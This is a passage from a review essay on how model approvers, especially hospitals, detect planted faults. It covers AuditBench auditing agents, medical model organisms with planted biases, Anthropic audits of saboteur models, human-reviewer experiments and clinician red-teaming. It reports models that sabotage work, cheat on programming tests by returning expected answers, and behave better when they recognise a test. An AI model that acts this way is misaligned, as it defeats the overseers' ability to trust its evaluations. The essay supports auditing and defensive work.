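| Conversations | Denials to imitate and admissions to avoid | −3.8 points |

The success of outside tools also depended on how the model was trained. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, in the last row, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An approver rarely knows how a fault got into a model, so the overall 58% is a poor forecast for any particular model.

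The success rates also leave out false alarms. A run could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and an approver would have to check all ten. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would clear a sound model.

Light retraining may offer another way to examine a model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a small part of the model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Hidden behaviours then appear even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The auditor must be able to retrain the model, and the method's developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

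### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools in AuditBench produced the right clue without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the investigator never used it. On behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the simple version.

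Other tools distracted it. One supplied summaries of test conversations, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read these summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these investigators used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Another tool pushed the model's activations towards "honesty", which often made it admit to faults it did not have. Success fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with plain chat.

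Sometimes the investigator saw the clue but drew no conclusion from it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The investigator saw a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Investigators also misread evidence from outside the model. When summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, they reported flattery.

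Clues helped the investigator most when they suggested a question to ask. With chat alone, it found that a model was sceptical of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two outside tools. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, none of the inside tools helped. User sampling did, because the target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies.

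A physician given a list of feature names would face the same difficulty, with less time and probably less experience with such lists. But the physician may be better at turning a clue into a question, because a feature about kidney function suggests specific patient cases to try on the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable investigators may narrow the gap, and Haiku 4.5 was small even among the models available in 2025.

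### Planted clinical biases

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted faults that a medical approver might meet. A "model organism" is a model given a known fault so that researchers can study how to detect it. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour one of three answers to multiple-choice medical questions: rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dose if the patient was Asian. They trained the models only to choose an answer, so any reasoning the models wrote out came from earlier training.

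An AI auditor examined 163 of these models three times each. It started with ten answers that showed the bias, which an approver would not normally have, and could then ask the model its own questions. Another model scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor identified the race bias best and the age bias worst.

The success of outside questioning closely followed how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. An auditor can read the bias directly if the model writes that a low dose suits an Asian patient, but has to notice a pattern across patients if the model cites kidney function and still chooses the low dose.

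An approver who suspects a bias can use the one-input change test here too, without the model's reasoning. If changing only the patient's age alters the answer in 60% of suitable questions, testing five pairs of questions that differ only in age has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4^5) of showing the effect at least once. The physician still has to decide whether age should matter in each case, since in medicine it often should.

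Tools that inspect a model's internals had mixed results. On the race bias, all three that Wang and colleagues tried improved the auditor's score. On the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the score by 0.21. Another result came from the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the activations at each layer into words. For one model with the race bias, it displayed "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside the patient's ethnicity, pointing to both the cautious treatment and its trigger.

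No single property of a model predicted when this tool would work. Among models with the race bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy gave more relevant words (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those that had kept more of their general conversational ability gave fewer (−0.40). In an older set of 19 models with harmless quirks, a simpler tool of the same kind worked better on models with more general knowledge. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to doubt any tool whose developers tested it on models that the planting process had damaged, because a hospital would probably be considering a model that works well in most respects.

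### Clinicians and internal features

In a few 2026 studies, clinicians helped evaluate what researchers find inside a model. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that correspond to 17 broad disease groups in 11 open models. They used hospital discharge notes that trained coders had already labelled with diagnoses, so they did not need a language model to name the features. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a disease group had a higher value on a random note from that group than on a random note from outside it 80% to 92% of the time. The ten best features for each group responded to full notes, but only two or three of them responded to the name of a diagnosis alone, so most of them depended on the description of the patient.

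Clinicians then compared the models' answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. For the pairs of answers that differed most in how strongly they activated the relevant features, the clinicians' preferences agreed with the activations 76% of the time. This supports a link between the features and good answers, but the clinicians were judging answers, not using the features to decide whether a model was safe.

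Basu and colleagues give a reason for caution about that step. They collected 400 patient messages and case descriptions, and physicians agreed that 144 of them described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an emergency. Qwen's replies flagged only 65 of the 144, a count that requires no access to the model's activations. Yet a simple classifier trained on those activations gave a random hazard a higher score than a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. An approver who saw only the classifier's result might conclude that the model handles emergencies well.

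The 98.2% probably overstates how well the activations separate danger from safety. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only which cases the physician wrote would score about 83%.

Basu and colleagues also tried to repair the model. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the 20 strongest to the levels seen in correctly flagged cases fixed none of the 79 missed hazards. This may be partly because their autoencoder learned from only 400 cases and had 1,455 active features per token, compared with 77 in *PSF-Med*. Another method, which pushed the activations towards those of correctly flagged cases, fixed 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 correct answers wrong.

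Clinicians have also judged explanations based on features. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists compared such explanations with those from a standard method for 50 patient episodes, using a model that read hospital measurements over time, not text. Overall, the specialists preferred the feature-based explanations for their clinical reasoning, usefulness and faithfulness to the model. However, a language model had written the explanations, and its medical knowledge could make them sound right even where they misdescribed the clinical model. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), clinicians working with the healthcare company Doctolib reviewed the interpretations of features in a medical search model. None of these studies tested whether a clinician could use features to find a planted fault.

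Many approvers could not use these methods. Orgad and colleagues point out that most of the methods require access to the model's weights and activations, which developers of the most powerful models often keep private. A hospital that buys access to such a model depends on the developer's own audit.

### What laboratories find before release

Anthropic has tested its own audit on models with planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

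The researcher identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur at least a 97% chance of being one and each harmless model less than 50%. Coin tosses would sort five models correctly once in 32 attempts, so this is encouraging but limited evidence. The automated report alone exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, sometimes with a written statement of intent, but the averages and summary obscured these cases. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An approver who receives a summary of thousands of tests should ask to see the worst results.

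The saboteurs did not try to hide, and the audit used only questioning. In the system card, a report published with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs in addition to questioning. Attribution graphs estimate how features influence one another and the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two examples of how the methods worked together in the Opus 4.6 audit.

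In one case, automated questioning showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the result of a tool it had used. When researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The activation reader suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. In the other case, questioning showed that an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The activation reader showed references to that language long before the reply began, so researchers looked for faulty training examples and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

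Inspection also raised doubts about whether tests show how a model behaves in use. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the activation reader's explanations referred to being tested in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat these figures as exact rates. But if a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, its test results will overstate its safety in use, and more tests of the same kind won't correct this.

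Anthropic's release note *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects a similar level in Fable 5, which is the same underlying model. Its *System Card* (September 2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology. An approver should therefore check which configuration the developer tested. A hospital also can't learn from the Mythos 5 assessment how often the model gives the wrong dose.

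*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June 2026, argues that some reassuring verdicts on the model were more confident than the methods justified. Monitoring the model's written reasoning misses anything it does not write, and the audit may underestimate how often the model recognises a test. The critique also objects that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A hospital can reduce that last problem by testing the model on its own clinical questions and having physicians, or a model from another developer, judge the answers.

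## Experiments on the people who review models

The graphs of an additive model contain every fault in that model, but a reviewer still has to notice a fault and act on it. Someone questioning a model from outside likewise has to think of the right question and recognise a wrong answer. Researchers have tested people on both tasks, but few of the participants were approvers. Many were members of the public, students or data scientists, and most of the clinicians were diagnosing a patient, not deciding whether a hospital should use the model.

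### A visible formula and two overpriced apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

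In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of 12 apartments. About a fifth of the people had no model to help them. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But people who saw a formula corrected these two prices less than people who saw the predictions without a formula.

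Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the unusual apartments because the formula gave them too much to read. Two later experiments fit this explanation. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the groups almost disappeared. An approver can likewise write down the expected direction of each effect before opening the graphs, and have a program mark the unusual cases.

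The formula in this study had no planted flaw. The model failed on two edge cases, and to catch them participants had to notice something odd about the apartments rather than the formula. The result is a reason not to rely on a readable model to reveal its edge cases. The study did not measure how often people miss a wrong effect that is visible on a graph.

### Data scientists who missed the spike at age 38

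Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested that more directly in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They altered US census data from 1994 and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then examined a model, using either the graphs of an additive model or SHAP charts of boosted decision trees. None were domain experts, and most did not know the dataset.

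For each problem, Kaur and colleagues asked participants a question that directed them to the relevant feature or chart. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer as finding the problem.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994, so the model might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
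| Age replaced by 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees split among three names for the same category | 1 of 11 |

Participants could recognise the first two problems from general experience, without finding anything odd in a graph. They found the other four in only 11 of 44 opportunities, or 25%. The false ages made the predictions spike at 38, and one participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Most people would doubt that income jumps at 38 and falls back at 39, so participants probably did not miss these problems because they lacked subject knowledge. They were confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

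Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as participants who saw the correct charts did. Across the survey, about two thirds of the ratings were above the midpoint and only 18.3% were below it. Many participants said they relied on intuition or the performance figures. The more experienced data scientists were less inclined to favour deployment after seeing nonsensical charts.

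People read the additive model's graphs more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when its graphs made no sense. These results support asking for a readable model, although the graphs did not make people less willing to deploy a faulty one.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) also asked 54 people whether dog classifiers, some of them defective, were ready for sale. Participants saw the classifiers' answers and heat maps of the parts of each photograph that had influenced those answers. They failed to identify the defective classifiers from the heat maps and relied mainly on whether the answers looked right.

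### Accepting a model because it uses the expected inputs

An explanation can lead reviewers to approve a model by naming inputs they already consider relevant. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with law students who knew something about bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which inputs a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most often objected to race and gender.

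Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from readable rules that used race and gender but neither of the preferred inputs. They also wrote three sets of substitute rules that imitated the model, each giving the same answer as the model for at least 97% of defendants. Forty-one students each saw one of the four versions and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
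|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | absent | 9.1% |
| First substitute | included | included | 10% |
| Second substitute | absent | absent | 70% |
| Third substitute | absent | included | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between the first two rows and the last two is much harder to attribute to chance.

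The substitutes could match the model's answers because the inputs were correlated, like leg weakness and inability to walk in the earlier example. In the bail data, a combination of permitted inputs could largely stand in for race and gender. A surrogate that agrees with a model on 98% of cases can therefore omit the input that would make an approver reject the model.

Nearly all the students who read the actual rules rejected them, which is good evidence for inspecting a model instead of a description of it. But their written reasons show that they mainly checked whether race and gender appeared. A model that reconstructed race from other inputs would pass that check. Lakkaraju and Bastani did not test the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer rejects a sound model because a correct effect looks strange.

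Six other students could ask for separate explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This suggests that reviewers do better when they can choose what to look at, but with six people the 95% confidence interval for the share who would trust the model is 0.4% to 64%.

One participant in Kaur's survey made a similar error, giving a plausible explanation of why marriage, race and a college education would naturally predict a high income, even though the chart they had seen was scrambled. More recently, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reported an online experiment in which explanations of a biased model came with different amounts of persuasive but uninformative material. As the title indicates, this material led people to support the model without justification.

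Before looking at the graph, a reviewer can guard against these errors by writing down what it would look like if the model were wrong. For the income model, a false age would produce a spike at a single value. A reviewer who has predicted that spike will find it harder to explain away.

### Explanations that did expose a bias

In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) found that heat maps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings, such as a classifier that separates huskies from wolves, but did little to help them understand models in more complex tasks. Fel suggests that the maps show which part of an image a model responds to, but not what it detects there. The problem is clear when a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, but when it highlights part of a lung, the model could be responding to a tumour, a scar or a mark left by the scanner.

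*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared how people who were not machine-learning experts responded to several kinds of chart explaining biased models. The better people understood a chart, the less they trusted the model, largely because they were more likely to notice its bias. Clearer explanations therefore do not always increase trust, and a developer who judges charts by how much users trust the model could end up choosing the one that hides the most bias.

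Inspecting a model's structure can also help people choose what to ask it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 online workers edited hotel reviews to try to make a classifier less confident in its answer. They could try several edits and see the result of each. No explanation helped them predict the classifier's answers, but two kinds helped them find edits that lowered its confidence: the coefficients of a linear model, and a summary of what a larger language model relied on overall. In AuditBench, internal clues similarly helped language-model auditors when the clues suggested what to ask.

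Evidence that doctors can read an additive model's graphs is encouraging but limited. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a clinical user study by Hegselmann and colleagues in which doctors could interpret them. Reviewers must read a graph correctly to find a fault in it, but Kaur's participants could often read the value at age 38 and still accept it.

### Trials with clinicians mostly concern one patient at a time

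In most experiments with clinicians, participants diagnose one patient at a time with a model's advice, usually without a record of the model's other errors. An approver, by contrast, decides once, before the model is used, and can compare hundreds of cases, look up their outcomes and refuse the model altogether. These trials therefore give better estimates of the harm a faulty model causes after approval than of the chance that an approver would have caught the fault.

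*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model with explanations raised this accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while advice from deliberately biased models without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the biased advice came with explanations, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

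The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who sees one such image might dismiss it as a quirk, but an approver who compared 50 could see the same irrelevant area highlighted each time. The trial did not test this kind of comparison.

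The figures can still help an approver judge the consequences of a known bias. If explanations accompany all the advice and the effects in practice match those in the trial, accuracy rises by 4.4 points for patients the bias does not affect and falls by 9.1 points for those it does. The gains and losses cancel when the bias affects 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%, of patients. If the bias affects a smaller share, the model improves average accuracy but still harms the affected patients, and an approver may reasonably refuse it for that reason.

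#### Later trials and the effect of experience

Newer studies confirm that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but their results differ on whether experience protects them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

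The first ten suggestions gave the radiologists little statistical reason for trust. Even ten correct answers on ten randomly drawn cases would leave the 95% upper bound on the model's error rate at 26%. An approver who starts with a few easy successes may likewise become less critical before reaching the harder cases.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians agreed with a model's advice 86% of the time on average, and agreement was often high even when the model was wrong. The more experienced clinicians agreed more, the reverse of the pattern among the radiologists. The group was very small, and the cases that the model got wrong also seemed harder for people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites an experiment on skin diagnoses in which experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better than members of the public. Seniority may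 help, but an organisation should not count on it to make up for a weak approval test.

Confidence is also an unreliable signal. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to be more confident when the system was on, but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy.

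Explanations often help little beyond the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) found that clinicians' existing attitude to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explanations.

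Some favourable results come from studies that could hardly have detected harm. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have raised their scores. An approver who receives a user study from a vendor should check how many of its cases contained wrong advice.

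Withholding doubtful advice is one alternative to explaining it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, using a mechanism that withheld every incorrect prediction. This reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition or a needed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In practice, no mechanism detects a model's errors perfectly.

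### Dermatologists who could adjust the model's reasoning

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let doctors inspect and question a model at the same time. The model scores 22 visual features that dermatologists use, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then computes a diagnosis from those scores. A doctor can move a slider to change any score and see whether the diagnosis changes. Some of the doctors also saw heat maps.

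Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of these images. The doctors used the sliders in 32 of their 120 judgements. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 65.6% of those cases, close to its accuracy, and in 81.8% of the other 88.

Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as they should. But doctors may have used the sliders because they already doubted a diagnosis. Accuracy hardly differed between doctors who used the sliders at least once (78.6%) and those who never did (78.0%). All twelve doctors saw the feature scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores improved on their unaided judgement.

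In a companion study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Those who saw the features behind the advice played more accurately than those who saw the advice alone. Letting people change the features brought no significant further gain.

Only 14 of the 93 changes made with the dermatology sliders altered the model's diagnosis, and correcting the features did not generally make the diagnosis more accurate. The model apparently weighed the features differently from the doctors, which the feature names could not show. An approver who saw "plaque" and "scale" on the list might assume that the model reasons like a dermatologist, but could quickly test that assumption by changing a feature that ought to matter.

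### Questioning a model in ordinary language

An expert who wants to question a model often needs software to run the tests. *TalkToModel* (2022) lets people type questions, such as why a model predicts a disease for a certain patient or what would happen if one value changed. It translates each question into a calculation on the model. In its user study, 73% of healthcare workers said they would use it over a conventional dashboard to understand a disease model. This preference doesn't show that the tool helps people find faults.

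*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early system, TalkToModel, interpreted only 76.8% of questions correctly. The paper's own system, which uses a newer language model, reached 94% on one set of 100 questions and 93% on another. With other language models, its accuracy ranged from 74% to 91%. Even at 94%, about six of every 100 answers would address a different question from the one the approver asked. The system describes the calculation it plans to run, so the approver should read that description before relying on the answer.

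Krjutškov and colleagues also tested the system with three energy specialists, each with 10 to 20 years of experience. Each specialist answered five questions about a model of a building's electricity use with a dashboard, then five similar ones by conversation. Together they got 14 of 15 right with the dashboard and all 15 by conversation. Practice on the first set could explain the difference. All three preferred the conversation.

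In one task, the specialists had to identify a case that the model got wrong, but the researchers planted no hidden fault and did not ask for an approval decision. The study shows that experts can get correct answers to questions that someone else has chosen. An approver also has to choose the questions, which is harder.

### Clinicians looking for unsafe chatbot answers

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. Each team included at least one physician and one computing specialist. The teams wrote difficult but realistic requests, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment. Two medically trained reviewers judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements.

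The teams wrote 376 prompts, and the researchers sent each to four versions of ChatGPT. Of the 1,504 replies, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. About half of those contained false information, a third showed bias, and nearly a quarter could have harmed a patient. The teams chose prompts to provoke failures, so the 20.1% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the way the experts found the errors is still useful.

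Clinicians contributed realistic cases and ethical difficulties, and technical participants knew how to word prompts that pushed the models towards their limits. The teams also changed one input at a time. When they changed only a patient's race, the plan after a fall included pain treatment for White patients but not for Black patients.

Giving a model a task that would break a rule revealed more than asking it about the rule. Models usually gave a warning when asked directly whether kidney tests should include a correction for race, but usually gave none when asked to calculate a result with the biased formula. Similarly, a chatbot may assure an approver that it protects privacy, then draft a letter that reveals a patient's diagnosis to a receptionist.

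Many errors took time to verify. According to one reply, a patient had never been pregnant, although her notes listed a caesarean section. Other replies cited real articles with the correct authors, journal and year, but the articles did not support the medical claim. A busy physician could easily accept such replies. The exercise cannot show how many errors the reviewers missed, because nobody knew the total in advance. A planted-flaw experiment with physician testers would give that figure.

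The same prompts also show how quickly an approval can go out of date. GPT-3.5 answered 279 of them appropriately, but 81 of those (29%) drew an inappropriate reply from at least one newer version. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each version answered each prompt only once and chatbots can vary their replies. Still, GPT-4o, the newest version, gave more inappropriate replies than GPT-4.0 (about 20%, compared with 16%). A hospital that keeps its test prompts can repeat them several times after every update, and add new ones in case the developer has trained the model on the old set.

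Other groups have since adopted the method. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026) found seven studies that used red teaming, some of which involved bioethicists as well as clinicians and computer scientists. The review also repeats a warning from Chang's exercise that indirect requests in an assertive tone were especially likely to produce false statements.

The way a clinician phrases a case can change the result of a test. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that this input can make an AI's recommendations better or worse. A physician who includes the correct diagnosis in every prompt may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. It is better to submit each case three times, with no suggested diagnosis, with the correct one and with a plausible wrong one. If the chatbot recommends the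 right treatment only when the physician has supplied the correct diagnosis, the test gives no evidence that it can catch a physician's mistake.

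## Reported cases in which a fault was found or missed

A reported case from a real approval can show how people found one fault, but not how many others they missed. An experiment with planted flaws can show how many were missed. Published cases are also a selected group, because a hospital that never notices a fault has nothing to report. They are most useful for learning what exposed a fault in practice, and whether an examination that took less work could have exposed it sooner.

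### The pneumonia models of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk patients at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the cost of a hospital case at $7,517 in 1994 and the cost of home treatment at no more than $421.

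The larger of the project's two datasets described 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight kinds of model using data from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Across the range examined, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients, and typically several hundred thousand, to show that logistic regression differed from any of the other models.

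Caruana and colleagues give the usually quoted comparison, in which a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The score is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient with a bad outcome than for a random patient without one. These figures match the 2005 results on the smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, where a bad outcome meant death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care.

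The team would lose less than that gap by choosing a readable model. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and fell to 0.774 only when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how it selected its inputs. A rule learner and a "simple Bayes" model both scored 0.851, and neither was significantly worse than the best neural network, which scored 0.863. The simple Bayes model adds up one effect per finding in log-odds, so it can be read much like an additive model. On the larger dataset, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

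#### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced statements that a doctor could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

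Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked its doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals would have admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and may seek help sooner. Early and aggressive treatment could have brought their death rate below that of other patients.

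This explanation is plausible, but the doctors inferred it without comparing how hospitals had treated the two groups. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule, so the story depends on accounts that a member of the team published about twenty years later. Caruana and colleagues did confirm that the effect is in the data by training an additive model on the larger dataset.

Even with readable rules, somebody had to notice one line in a long list. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained 204 rules on average, and a weighted vote settled the outcome when rules disagreed. It helped that this line looks strange even to a person with no medical training.

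#### Why the test results looked good

The larger dataset included only patients whom doctors had admitted to hospital. If an asthmatic patient survived because of intensive care, a low-risk label for that patient counted as correct. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of patients labelled low-risk to die. One of the rule sets that Ambrosino and colleagues tested met this standard. It labelled 35% of patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. This is good evidence about how such patients fare in hospital, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if doctors sent them home.

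In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma. An approver could have seen the danger from the study's documentation, without querying or reading any model, by asking which patients had survived because of treatment that similar patients might not get if the model were used.

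The smaller dataset included people treated at home, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the 2005 test, the neural network would have sent 394 of 686 patients home. Five of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome, a slightly lower rate than among the patients whom doctors had actually treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how those patients would have done at home.

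#### Why the team rejected the network

The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma effect, the neural network had certainly picked it up too. They knew they could repair the network by retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or changing the training data so that every asthmatic patient counted as a death. They rejected it anyway because they could not tell what else might be wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

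The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same false association about asthma, but as a single negative weight, which they could change to zero or a positive number.

### What one pair of questions would have shown

According to the published accounts, the team inferred that the network had the asthma fault. Anyone who had read the asthma rule could easily have tested for the fault by entering one patient with and without a history of asthma and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Before the rule appeared, though, someone would have had to think of asking about asthma.

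Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death in their additive model, as asthma did. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, and Caruana believes that the 1990s network had learned both effects without anyone knowing. If the team had repaired the asthma fault and then used the network, these patients might have been sent home too. The team had physicians, machine-learning researchers and a clear example of the kind of fault to look for, yet about two decades passed before anyone reported the others. The delay probably overstates how hard these faults were to find, since the team had little reason to keep searching a network it had already shelved.

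An examiner who tested the inputs systematically would not have needed to suspect a fault beforehand. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, 27 of them categorical and nearly all of those yes/no. Entering one patient and then switching each of the 27 in turn takes 28 queries, or 560 for 20 patients. A program could average the changes and list the 27 effects. A physician reading the list would see asthma, chest pain and heart disease with the wrong sign, much as Caruana and colleagues saw them on the graphs. The case is therefore better evidence for giving the approver a complete list of effects than for inspecting the network's structure.

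Such a list is still weaker than the graphs, because an average over a few patients can hide an effect that reverses in others. The examiner also has to vary each numerical input across its whole range. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) report in *GAM CHANGER* that the additive model's dip in risk after age 100 also appears in a random forest and in boosted trees. An examiner who stopped at age 95 would have missed the dip in all three models.

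#### The same effect can be right for one purpose

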